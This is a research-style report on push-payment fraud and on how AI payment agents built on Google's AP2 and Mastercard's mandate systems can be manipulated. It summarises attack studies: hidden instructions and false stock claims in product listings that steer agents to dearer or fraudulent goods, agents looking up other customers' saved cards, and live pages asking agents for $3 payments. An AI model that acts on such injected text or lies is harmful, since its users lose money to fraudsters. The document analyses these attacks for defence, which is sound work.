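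UK Finance's explanation is that banks have better tools against redirection. A name check or an on-screen warning may interrupt a payment to the wrong account, but an investor who trusts the payee will probably continue. Investment scams also tend to begin with small payments that look normal. This explanation is plausible, but the yearly totals cannot separate the effect of the banks' tools from changes in fraudsters' methods. Losses from redirected payments rose to about £284 million in 2021, the year after Confirmation of Payee launched, before starting to fall. Some of the recent growth in malicious-payee fraud also comes from older fraud that victims have only now recognized, although UK Finance doubts that this accounts for all of it.

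The trend is bad for people whose AI agents shop for them, because the growing kind of fraud is the one where British users have the weaker claim that a payment was unauthorized.

### A closer look at invoice scams

The £900 invoice belongs with invoice and mandate scams, as do the frauds against Mr G and Bilal. The 2,305 such cases in 2025 were the fewest since the series began and less than half the number in 2020. But the average loss rose over that period from about £14,600 to £17,900.

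UK Finance attributes 68% of invoice scam losses, or £28 million, to business accounts, in 1,217 cases. The average loss was about £23,000 per business case and £12,200 per personal case. Victims got back 48% of their money overall, but personal customers got back about 71% and businesses 38%. Part of that difference is probably due to the reimbursement requirement, which does not cover larger companies.

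Banks find these payments hard to screen because they look like the business's usual payments. UK Finance points out that businesses regularly make large genuine payments. A building firm may pay a timber merchant £20,000 every month, while a sudden payment of that size from a household to a stranger would be unusual. The fraudster also copies a real debt, so the amount, the date and the supplier's name can all be what the business expects. Only the account number is new, which also happens when a genuine supplier changes banks.

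Fraud is also very rare among business payments. *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) uses data from banks that handle more than 60% of payments started through Open Banking. In the first quarter of 2026, 0.003% of these business payments were fraudulent, compared with 0.024% of consumer payments.

Suppose a filter catches 90% of frauds and wrongly stops 1% of genuine payments. Out of a million business payments, 30 would be fraudulent. The filter would catch 27 of them and stop about 10,000 genuine payments, or roughly 370 false alarms for every fraud it caught, compared with about 46 for consumers. A bank that checked every alarm with its business customers would delay many payments for wages and supplies. The true ratios may be quite different, because the fraud rates include unauthorized fraud and come from one way of starting payments, which businesses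 use relatively little, but the eightfold difference between businesses and consumers is still large enough to matter.

A £900 payment would attract even less attention. In 2025 the average fraudulent payment in a business invoice scam was about £13,400. A criminal who has to study a victim's correspondence and wait for the right invoice has good reason to go after large sums, but one who sends the same hidden text to thousands of agents can settle for small ones. An agent with a £1,000 limit couldn't make larger payments anyway. Small payments can add up, as in purchase scams, which averaged about £670 a case and totalled £118.1 million.

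One finding about delegated payments is more encouraging. With a variable recurring payment, an Open Banking customer permits a third party to make repeated payments within agreed limits, much as the microbusiness owner did with the agent. Delesalle and Davey found a fraud rate of 0.007% for these payments in early 2026, compared with 0.026% for single immediate payments. A standing permission is therefore not necessarily riskier than a separate order for each payment. But the low rate may reflect who receives these payments, and it is weak evidence about software that takes its payment details from strangers' emails.

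### Where the scams start

In 2025, 66% of APP cases began online and 17% through telecoms, mainly phone calls and text messages. The online cases accounted for only 32% of losses because so many of them were small purchase scams. Telecoms cases accounted for 28%. Email, which UK Finance lists separately from other online sources, accounted for 1% of cases and 7% of losses. In the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter, the online share of cases fell to 58% and the telecoms share was 16%, and each accounted for a third of losses.

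These shares are less reliable than the loss totals. They come from closed cases that payment firms enter on a shared platform, and UK Finance cannot inspect the individual records. They also depend on victims' memories, and a victim may not know where the fraud began. Bilal would have pointed to the second email from his supplier's address, but the fraudster must have got into the supplier's account earlier. In 2025 firms could not identify the source of 11% of cases, which made up 24% of losses. UK Finance also has an interest in the result, because it wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention.

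An agent that compares products on marketplaces and social media will read the same listings and adverts that deceive human buyers, so the large online share is relevant to it. An agent that works only with text cannot take a phone call, so a fraudster who relies on an urgent voice would need another way to reach it. Email's small share is misleading for an agent that settles invoices, because that agent works entirely through email. Email accounts for 1% of cases and 7% of losses, almost exactly the shares of invoice and mandate scams in the APP totals. The two sets of cases may not be the same, but the match suggests that email fraud is uncommon and expensive.

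The figures also describe how fraudsters reach people, who have to notice an advert before it can deceive them. An AI agent may follow instructions in web page text that is invisible to human visitors, and the page does not have to belong to a shop or mention money. The British data do not show how often fraudsters would use this route.

### Which scams have a counterpart for agents

Invoice fraud, in which a scammer changes the bank details on a bill, applies most directly to AI agents. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, includes a task in which the user asks an agent to pay a bill containing text meant to make the agent send money to an attacker's account. In one version, the text is written as if it came from the user. This resembles a CEO scam, in which an employee obeys a message because it seems to come from the person in charge.

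A mandate scam can do lasting damage because once a business has replaced a supplier's account number in its records, later payments also go to the wrong account. The equivalent for an agent is a false entry in its memory. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) tests this with a forged customer question and answer on a product page, which tells a shopping agent to save a new payment address for future use. In one run that the paper describes in detail, the attack failed because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had found official payment instructions on another product's page and followed those. A careful bookkeeper would also check a second source, but an agent can't do this if the latest invoice is its only record of the supplier's account.

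In the agent equivalent of a purchase scam, the agent chooses a fraudulent shop, as in the walking boots example. The closest experiment is in *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Google's system for authorizing agents' payments through signed mandates. Instructions hidden in product descriptions changed how a shopping agent ranked the products. The experiment was about which product the agent chose, and a seller who cheats this way might still deliver it. But a fraudster with a fake shop could use the same technique to get chosen, or could offer a low price and invented reviews, as fraudsters do with people.

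Other types of fraud apply to agents in part. An agent that pays bills could pay a fictitious fine, and one that books holidays could put down a deposit on a villa that does not exist. Investment scams, the largest type by value, would matter only for agents that users trust with their savings. Such an agent might believe a fraudulent fund's website and choose the fund for the same reasons that another agent chooses a fraudulent shop, although it would not be greedy or afraid of missing out.

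Romance scams have no clear counterpart in attacks on AI agents. The fraudster builds a relationship and then asks for help with a visa or a hospital bill, and the victim makes 9.7 payments on average, more than in any other type of fraud in the data. An agent has no romantic relationship to lose, and its user is unlikely to have asked it to find a partner and send them money. If the victim tells an agent to make the transfers, the fraudster has deceived the victim, and the agent is only following instructions. "Safe account" calls, which frighten people about their savings, also lack a clear counterpart. An agent might obey a false security warning, but not out of the fear that makes a person hurry.

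Romance scams caused only 7% of APP losses in 2025, so leaving them out changes little. Because investment scams caused 38%, the overlap between human and agent fraud depends heavily on whether people let agents invest.

Some attacks on agents fall outside UK Finance's two kinds. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A false "correction" in the transaction data changes the total, so the agent pays the colleague the wrong amount. Nobody redirected the payment, and the colleague may be honest. In another example, the user wants to move a refund into a savings account, but an injected command makes the agent pay a bill instead. This user did not intend to pay another person, which both of UK Finance's definitions require.

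### No official count of losses from manipulated agents

There appears to be no official figure, in the UK or elsewhere, for how much money users have lost through manipulated AI agents. The closest source is *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. It summarizes findings by the security company Zscaler on two active campaigns that used hidden instructions on malicious websites. The entry mentions financial losses but gives no total. It is evidence that criminals are trying the method, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

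The FBI counted $893 million of losses in AI-related complaints in its 2025 report on internet crime, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Those complaints concern criminals who used AI to deceive people, for instance with fake profiles and synthetic conversations, so the figure does not measure losses from manipulated AI agents.

British banks would have trouble recording losses from manipulated AI agents, so the lack of a count does not mean that the losses are small. A bank that learned of the £900 payment could file it as an invoice scam, treat it as unauthorized fraud, or leave it out as a dispute between the owner and a software company. Banks often fail to classify even payments made by deceived people. Delesalle and Davey report that banks record a material share of APP fraud in Open Banking as "Unknown" or "Other". To count the losses from agents, UK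 Finance would need to ask its members whether an AI agent had ordered the payment, and the members would need a way to find out.

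## How manipulated agents make payments that look valid

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches signed mandates to every purchase. These would help payment firms count the payments that AI agents order, but firms could not tell from them which agents had been deceived. Security researchers published three studies of attacks on AP2 during 2026, and none of the attacks described here needed a forged signature.

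### Who signs what

A digital signature is a value computed from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that document. If somebody changes a single character afterwards, the check fails.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification released in April 2026, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order. The merchant sells them, and a payment processor collects payment for the merchant. A "Credential Provider", in effect the user's wallet, holds the card or other means of payment. The "Trusted Surface" is a screen where the user reads and approves what the agent has prepared, and it must run on ordinary code without a language model.

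Suppose a user who wants walking boots is present to approve the purchase.

1. The agent picks a pair, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the boots and their price.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate for the shop and a Payment Mandate for the wallet. Both contain a hash of the shop's checkout, a short fingerprint that ties them to this order.
3. The approval screen shows the details to the user, who approves them, and the mandates are now signed.
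4. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and its processor takes the payment. The shop and the processor then return signed receipts.

If the user will be away, they approve "open" mandates in advance. These set limits on a future purchase and contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds the boots, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The wallet and the shop check the closed mandates against the limits.

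AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set on a payment, including permitted payees, an amount range, a total budget and a date window. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* adds limits on merchants and items. In the worked example for payments, the open mandate allows up to $200 to a single shop and expires after an hour. The agent signs a payment of $199 thirteen seconds after the mandate is issued.

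| Signer | What they sign | What the signature proves |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The checkout | This merchant offered these goods at this price |
| User, or the agent's provider for the user | A particular purchase, or limits on a later one | The holder of the key approved these details |
| Agent, if the user is away | A particular purchase | The agent named in the open mandate chose this purchase |

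The "user's" signature may come from the company that provides the agent instead of from the user's own key. AP2 allows this if the wallet and the merchant trust that company, and the $200 example includes a key labelled as the provider's. A signature from the provider proves that the company vouched for the user's approval.

Mastercard announced a similar system, developed with Google, in March 2026. Under its draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a credential provider first vouches for the user, who then signs either a final purchase or a set of limits valid for between 24 hours and 30 days. An agent working within limits signs the final purchase itself. Software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant against the limits, but not the product's name, brand, colour or size, which are included only as information. The checks would stop an agent with permission to spend up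 to $300 at one tennis shop from paying $400 or using another shop, but not from buying a blue racket when the mandate said "red". Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026), presents the system as evidence that agents follow their users' instructions. The checks support that claim for the price and the shop, but much less for the choice of goods.

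### What happens before anyone signs

The shopping agent writes the contents of both AP2 mandates, and the specification leaves open how the agent works out what its user wants. To choose boots, it must read product descriptions, delivery terms and prices, most of which sellers write. The same model that reads this text fills in the goods, the payee and the maximum amount. If the text misleads the model, the signatures will protect the wrong details from later changes.

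Paper forms have the same weakness. Mr G's brother signed the form at Danske Bank, and his signature was genuine even though a fraudster had chosen the account number.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to AP2 in *Beyond the Mandate* and rated eight as high risk. They found no complete public AP2 service to test, so they built their own. In ten of the threats, the mandate has a meaning the user did not intend. For example, an agent may invent a limit when it should have asked for one, or the approval screen may show a summary that differs from the fields underneath.

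Some of the other threats do not involve deceiving a model about a purchase. In one demonstration, a camera shop's competitor runs a tool on a platform that both businesses use, and gives it a name similar to that of the official price-quoting tool. Some of the shopping agent's requests go to the competitor's tool, which gives correct quotes and collects the transaction numbers. The competitor then uses a transaction number to ask the wallet for credentials, and the wallet responds because the request arrives through a legitimate channel. This is closer to impersonation, and so to unauthorized fraud, than to the case of the £900 invoice.

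### How a $50 request becomes permission to spend $80

In the demonstration most directly relevant to manipulated payments, a user asks a shopping agent for one camera at no more than $50 and then leaves. The shopping agent consists of several smaller agents. One of them compares each draft mandate with the user's request and must raise an alarm if the amount is too high or a restriction is missing.

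Before the purchase, somebody changes the agent's written instructions so that it may accept a difference if the circumstances seem to justify one. The merchant may take advantage of this change without having caused it.

The merchant states in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be determined at checkout. Its quoting tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies the range into the open Payment Mandate. Because it has no payee to copy, it leaves out the list of permitted payees. The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alarm.

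The approval screen then shows the user a camera expected to cost $50. It presents the $80 ceiling and the open choice of payee as leeway for the checkout. The user approves. Later, the merchant signs a checkout for the same camera at $80, and the agent signs the closed mandates.

The payment passes every check because the merchant's signature is genuine, the hashes match, $80 is within the permitted range, and the mandate has no list of allowed payees. The merchant gains $30. The missing list does no further harm here because the merchant itself takes the money, but under the same mandate the agent could have paid up to $80 to anyone.

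Aviv and colleagues report that the attack fails if any one step is missing, so the original alarm rule would have stopped it. The user could also have noticed the $80, but approval as a safeguard depended on a person questioning an explanation that the agent had already accepted. Whether such approval counts as legal consent is a separate question. The demonstration shows that the sequence is possible in a system built for the purpose, but it does not measure how often the attack would work.

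The proposed remedies take the decision away from the model. Fixed code would apply the alarm rule, and developers would have to approve and record any change to an agent's instructions. The agent could take a price from a merchant's text but could not use that text as a reason to raise the maximum payment. The approval screen would show the exact maximum, indicate when no payee was named, and reject a maximum above the user's limit.

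That last check works only if the screen gets the user's limit from a source other than the agent. If the user mentions $50 only to the agent, and the agent passes on $80, the screen has nothing to compare the $80 with. The user could avoid this problem by typing the limit into the approval screen, but would lose some of the convenience of asking an agent.

### Experiments on shopping agents

The earliest of the three studies is *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026). The experimenters built an AP2 shopping system from four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every trial used the same request, for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with honest product descriptions, no irrelevant product ranked first. In ten trials with instructions hidden in a description, the attacker's product ranked first every time, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

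Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 72%. A user who was present might also have rejected the wrong shoes at the approval screen.

In ten more trials, a dishonest user tried to make the system reveal another customer's data. The system did so in two trials and partly complied in three others.

In September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) published a much larger set of tests in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They used Google's unmodified sample code for AP2, in the version where the user confirms the cart. The attacker was a merchant who controlled the text of its own product listings.

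One attack used that text to make the agent look up a different customer's saved payment methods. It worked in 90% of 50 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample code's default model. The wallet accepted any email address the agent supplied. This lookup happens before a cart exists, so no mandate covers it. The agent obtained only a card label, such as the brand and last four digits, which cannot be used by itself to make a payment. The protocol's vendor accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug.

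Another attack changed the cart, for instance by adding an item or altering a price. It succeeded in 56% of 50 trials on the same model, and the signatures on the altered carts were valid.

Both results came from the last of three rounds in which the researchers refined the wording of their attacks. The lookup attack had succeeded in 32% of trials in the first round and 60% in the second, while the cart attack had succeeded in 14% and then 34%. The final figures show what a persistent attacker could achieve, and criminals have good reason to keep refining their wording if they can test it on a copy of the sample code.

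In the last attack, the merchant's text contained a false statement about the products rather than an instruction. For example, it said that the cheaper product had been discontinued and the more expensive one was its replacement. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the successor to the default model, the agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. The rate with the older model was 23.3%, so upgrading made this weakness worse. The resulting cart names a real listing at its displayed price, so signature and hash checks detect nothing wrong.

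Lying to an agent resembles ordinary fraud more closely than giving it hidden commands does. An agent that picks the more expensive boots because a seller lied about stock acts on a false statement, as Mr G did, whether or not software can believe things.

Louck and colleagues ran the false-statement attack on many other models. It succeeded in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials across 17 versions of Google's models, 41.1% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and only 1.2% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 instead declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, suggested a third product, or checked with the merchant whether the cheaper one was available. In a separate set of 32 scenarios, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed the false statement in 3.1% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in none.

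Models that refuse explicit instructions may still act on false factual claims. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an explicit instruction to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios, but it acted on a false factual claim in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. Across 27 models from six organizations, false factual claims worked 71.8% of the time.

The way the text reaches the agent also matters. Google's consumer assistant rejected the false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it in, but followed it in all 12 trials when the assistant fetched it from a web page. A page without the claim never changed the assistant's recommendation. Shopping agents also fetch their product information. However, the assistant only made recommendations in this test, and there were too few trials to give a precise rate.

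### Live web pages that ask agents for money

Criminals have begun to publish pages aimed at agents that can pay. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* is the security company Zscaler's own account of the two campaigns in the OECD's incident monitor. One campaign used a website that posed as documentation for programming software. The operators filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when a developer or a developer's agent looked for help with an error.

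The page used hidden text to offer agents a $3 licence that would supposedly fix the error. It repeated this false offer in the structured data that websites provide for search engines, which some agents may trust more than ordinary text. The page gave a card payment link and a cryptocurrency wallet address, and it produced a fake licence key after a cryptocurrency payment. People who opened the page also saw payment options, so it was set up to defraud both humans and software.

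Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a closed environment with no real money. Four of the 26 models it tested made the payment: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.3 70B. Zscaler describes the results as measurable real-world impact, but a closed test can't show that. The criminals' cryptocurrency address had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks these payments may have come from earlier attacks. Its report does not confirm any payment by an agent outside the test.

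The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell models to treat the copy as the official site. No model accepted the copy when it could also see the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 judged the copy legitimate in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that the criminals asked for only $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual spending limits, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. He recommends that a person approve every payment an agent makes. That would stop some of these frauds, but a developer who sees a plausible request for a $3 licence may well approve it.

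Under British fraud categories, the $3 licence is a purchase scam with a malicious payee, though UK Finance's APP figures would not include it because the money does not move by bank transfer.

### Fake shops with nothing hidden

A fraudster can also mislead an AI system by publishing a convincing fake shop, as happened with the retailer Russell & Bromley. It went into administration in January 2026, and Next bought it. The old business stopped trading and no official website remained, but shoppers kept searching for one. Fraudsters put up copies at addresses that combined the brand's name with words such as "official" or "London", and some offered discounts of up to 80%, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026).

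The scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT recommended these copies when asked for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, Futurism reported in June. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that somebody might have "poisoned" the model, but the copies may simply have been the best match for the question because the genuine site was gone. According to Talk Android's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results*, some of them disappeared from the results after OpenAI heard about them.

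*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Podqi counted a site as risky if it imitated a real retailer, used the name of a defunct one or sold knockoffs. When an answer included a risky site, the chatbots recommended it 57% of the time, mentioned it without comment 34% of the time and warned the shopper away only 9% of the time.

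If an agent could complete the purchase itself, the shopper would lose the last chance to notice something odd, such as an 80% discount. AP2's signatures would not replace that check, because a fake shop that had gained access to the system could sign its own checkout. The signature would correctly prove that the shop had offered the bag at that price.

### Whether agents can learn to resist

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and instructs developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. Prompt injection is hard to prevent partly because language models take in instructions and information as a single stream of text.

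Better separation of orders from information would not stop the false-statement attack, because a seller's claim about stock is information. Products do go out of stock and newer versions do replace them, so a shopping agent has to use such claims. It will sometimes believe a false one, since the wording of a well-made lie doesn't distinguish it from an honest product notice.

The results for Claude Opus 5 are the best counterevidence. They show that a commercial model can treat a seller's claim as something to verify, and developers could train others to do the same. But asking the merchant about availability helps little if the merchant is lying, just as calling the number on a fake website helps little when the fraudster controls that number.

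An attacker can gain even from a low failure rate. At 1.2%, an attacker whose false claim was read by 1,000 agents would make about 12 sales, with a range of 2 to 65 given the uncertainty in the estimate. An attacker who tuned the wording to that model might make more.

Users and payment firms also have no easy way to choose a resistant model. In these tests, neither a model's price nor its developer predicted its resistance. In a wider comparison of the attack on saved payment methods, one of Google's models complied in 5% of trials and another in 95%. A wallet that receives a signed mandate may have no information about which model wrote it.

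Complete resistance to manipulation may still be possible, but this evidence means that nobody designing a payment system today can rely on it. AP2 instead tries to limit the damage. According to its security document, checking the limits in the mandate keeps the worst loss "strictly bounded" even if an agent chooses badly.

### Limits enforced outside the model

A spending limit in AP2 works because the software that enforces it does not read the merchant's text. The wallet compares the amount in the closed mandate with the maximum in the open one. A false story about discontinued boots can change the agent's choice, but it cannot get a £400 payment past a £150 limit. AP2 requires ordinary code to do the checking, even in a wallet that uses a language model for other tasks.

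Louck and colleagues tested this by applying AP2's own checks to carts that attackers had already corrupted, using results from 27 models.

| What the attacker changed | Cases | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | 634 | A list of permitted payees rejected all of them |
| Price, from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum equal to the requested price rejected all of them |
| Unrequested item, with the total unchanged | 597 | The maximum amount accepted all of them |
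| Dearer product | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them, but a generous budget would not |

Fixing the payee and setting an exact maximum amount worked well, regardless of which model had been fooled or how clever the text was. The failures were just as consistent, because a limit on the total cannot block a change that leaves the total the same.

The protection exists only if somebody sets the limits. Google's sample agent for purchases made with the user present leaves them empty, and AP2's software reports no violations when the list is empty. The $80 camera shows that a limit can be wrong even when somebody has set it. Units can also cause mistakes, because AP2's page on Payment Mandates defines the maximum as a whole number of cents but gives "100.50" in one example. Software that read a limit of 10,050 cents as dollars would allow payments up to a hundred times the intended maximum.

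A list of payees may also identify them imprecisely. AP2 identifies a payee by a reference number, a name and an optional website, but its payee entry has no field for a bank account number. For a bank transfer, payee verification must therefore connect the named supplier to the right account. Aviv and colleagues point out that when a purchase goes through a marketplace, AP2 may identify only the marketplace, so a user who permits payments to it may in effect permit payments to any seller on it.

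Splitting a sum into several payments can get round a per-payment limit, as with the £4,500 sent in five payments of £900. For agents that pay more than once, AP2 offers a total budget, which requires someone to keep a running total. For single purchases, its security document tells the shopping agent's model not to approve several orders under the same open mandate. The document says wallets and processors "may" reject the extra orders, but does not require them to. If they do not, the protection depends on the model following that instruction, even though AP2 treats the model as a potential attacker.

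Louck and colleagues propose additional checks, called A-VIP, for frauds that stay within the limits. The wallet would use the customer's login to decide whose payment methods to look up, so the agent could not request another customer's. Other checks compare the final cart with the listing that the agent saw and require the money to go to the merchant that displayed the product. In their tests, these checks blocked the attacks on the lookup and the cart without stopping any legitimate purchase. The system ran on a laptop without calling a language model.

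The same checks accepted all 68 carts in which a false statement had led the agent to a more expensive product, because those carts matched their listings. A-VIP therefore asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request, unless the user has set a budget. This rule flagged all 68 carts.

The system's checks inconvenience people who want the more expensive product. Louck and colleagues tested 24 honest requests for which that product was the right choice, and the system asked for confirmation in all 16 cases without a budget and in none of the eight with one. Setting a budget removes the interruptions, but it also lets a seller steer the agent to anything below the limit without the user being asked to confirm. The part of A-VIP that scans sellers' text for suspicious wording did worse. It wrongly flagged 12% of harmless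 material in one test, and attackers who could see its verdicts got 79% of the cart instructions past it by rewriting them.

A rule that flags overspending will also miss a fraudster who offers the lowest price. An 80% discount on a Russell & Bromley bag would make the fake shop the cheapest match, so A-VIP would issue no prompt. A spending limit would not stop the payment either, since the price would be well below it. A list of permitted shops would, but the user would need to know which shops were genuine, and in this case the official site no longer existed.

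Limits set outside the model therefore protect best when the user knows in advance whom to pay. If the user asks an agent to buy walking boots from any retailer, a £150 limit caps the loss but does not prevent it. A $3 licence fits within almost any limit, and a fraudster could still profit well from small payments by many agents.

Such controls would work better against the £900 invoice. If the microbusiness had stored each supplier's account number where the agent could not change it, and the bank or payment software had refused to pay any other account, the mule would have received nothing even if the hidden text had completely fooled the agent. The same rule would block a payment whenever a genuine supplier changed banks, and someone at the business would then have to check whether the new account belonged to the supplier.

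## What payee verification can and cannot catch

The owner of the microbusiness could phone the supplier to ask about a new account number. The bank that holds the account also knows whose it is, and payee verification shares part of that information with the payer before the money leaves. The service is called Confirmation of Payee in the UK and Verification of Payee in the EU.

### How a British check works

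Pay.UK, which sets the rules for Confirmation of Payee, explains the service in *Common Confirmation of Payee questions answered*. Suppose the owner wants to pay a new supplier called Alder Timber.

1. The owner enters the name "Alder Timber", a sort code and an account number, and says whether the account is personal or business.
2. The owner's bank sends these details to the bank that holds the account.
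3. That bank compares "Alder Timber" with the name on the account. A business can match on its registered name or on a trading name registered to the account.
4. It returns one of four answers, which the owner's bank displays.
5. The owner decides whether to pay.

| Answer | What the payer sees |
|---|---|
| Match | Confirmation that the details fit |
| Close match | The real name on the account, with a chance to correct the entry |
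| No match | A warning, and advice to contact the payee. The real name stays hidden |
| Unavailable | A message that the bank could not check the name |

A check may be unavailable because the request timed out, the account does not exist, or the payee's bank does not offer the service. Banks can also opt vulnerable payees out. The Payment Systems Regulator's 2022 consultation paper *Confirmation of Payee* gives the example of a payee in an abusive relationship.

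A payer who sees "no match" can usually still make the payment. The regulator's paper describes this as paying "at their own risk", and Revolut's *What does a close match mean in Confirmation of Payee?* warns customers that if they ignore a close match, the firm may be unable to get their money back. But the regulator's paper predates the reimbursement requirement, under which a victim who ignored a warning may still be owed a refund.

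British banks must run the check when a customer adds a payee or changes a payee's details. They might not repeat it for later payments to the same payee, so a false account number that gets into a saved record can stay there.

In February 2026 the Payment Systems Regulator fined Bank of Ireland UK £3.8 million after customers sent about £6.9 billion without the required payee checks. According to the regulator's *Decision Notice* (2026), the bank could answer other banks' verification requests from October 2022, but its platform for larger businesses did not fully start sending requests until January 2025, 14 months after the deadline.

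### How the EU's rules differ

Payment firms in the euro area have had to offer Verification of Payee since 9 October 2025, at no extra charge to the payer. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes almost the same steps as the British check, with an international account number (IBAN) instead of a sort code and account number. The EU check also covers transfers to payees the customer has paid before.

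Article 5c of the EU's Instant Payments Regulation says payment firms must not let the check prevent a payer from authorizing a transfer. If the firm checked properly and the payer ignored a mismatch, the firm is not liable merely because the money reached the wrong person. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) likewise tells customers that the decision remains the payer's responsibility. If the firm failed to check and the money went astray as a result, it must refund the payer without delay. This duty is separate from the EU's wider rules on refunds for fraud.

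Businesses often send many payments in one file, such as a payroll or a month's supplier invoices. Article 5c lets them opt out of the check for these batches, an option that consumers do not have. The Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025) mentions that an industry group at the association devoted its first note on the new service to batches because they caused practical difficulties. If a business has opted out, an AI agent that puts its invoice payments into one file will get no warning about any of them.

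A payment initiation service provider that supplies the payee's name or account number must ensure that the information is correct. A licensed provider of an AI agent could hardly meet this duty by copying both details from an emailed invoice.

### British evidence on the effects

The six largest British banking groups introduced Confirmation of Payee in 2020, covering about 90% of transactions. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) compares these groups with firms that had not yet introduced the check, looking only at the four types of scam that involve redirected payments. It estimates the effect for four periods, each starting in the third quarter of 2020.

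| End of period | Change in value of scams | Change in number of scams |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

The number of scams fell by more than their value, which suggests that the check stopped mainly smaller scams. The effect then disappeared. Fraudsters may have learned to persuade victims to ignore the warning, as four payment firms told the regulator. The comparison with firms that lacked the check may also have become less reliable as more of them adopted it voluntarily.

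Even the early results may overstate the benefit, because fraudsters can move to firms without the check. Suppose 80 of every 100 scams go to firms with the check and 20 to firms without it. If fraudsters move four scams to firms without the check, scams fall by 5% at firms with it and rise by 20% at firms without it. Comparing the two groups then shows a relative fall of about 21%, although there are still 100 scams. The regulator found some evidence of this movement. Firms without the check handled less than 5% of Faster Payments but received 15% to 20% of the relevant scams by value.

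That movement was also an argument for extending the check to everyone, since fraudsters would have had no reason to move if the check had no effect. A technology provider told the regulator that fraud and misdirected payments had both fallen by more than three quarters in another European country with almost complete coverage. The provider stood to gain from wider adoption, and the regulator thought the figure might overstate what the UK could expect. The regulator estimated that requiring about 400 more firms to join would cost around £20 million a year and prevent £6.5 million to £19 million of fraud, though it considered the benefit figure an underestimate.

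The evidence is better for honest mistakes, such as a mistyped account number. In the first full year of checks, the value of accidentally misdirected payments from the six groups fell by 35% relative to all their payments, and the number fell by 28%. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, but people who mistype a number do not change their methods to get around a check.

Confirmation of Payee now covers about 99% of Faster Payments. It may have helped reduce losses from redirected payments since 2021, but the fall does not prove it, because banks introduced other fraud controls over the same years and the reimbursement requirement gave them a stronger reason to use those controls. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) did not assess Confirmation of Payee. A comparison group would also be hard to find today because almost every firm takes part.

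The Payment Systems Regulator's managing director nevertheless called the service "a significant success story in preventing fraud" in *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. The only figures the article gives for the service are the number of firms taking part, their coverage and the number of daily checks. These show that people use the service, but not how much fraud it prevents.

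### Early results from the EU

Payment firms in the EU adopted payee verification quickly. The scheme for exchanging verification requests had more than 2,700 participants within six months, according to the European Payments Council's *2025* (2026).

In Luxembourg, 60% of checks returned a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, and verification was not possible in the other 7%. These figures come from *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, by the country's bankers' association, ABBL. Worldline's *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone* reports 61% match, 25% close match and 14% no match. Worldline sells checking technology, so it has reasons to present the launch favourably, but its no-match share is the same as ABBL's.

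Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* found that warnings had little effect on the number of transfers in the first weeks, though French banks had feared they would scare customers into abandoning transfers. It cites data from STET, which routes payee checks for most French banks, in which 80% of 180 million transactions returned a match or partial match during the first month.

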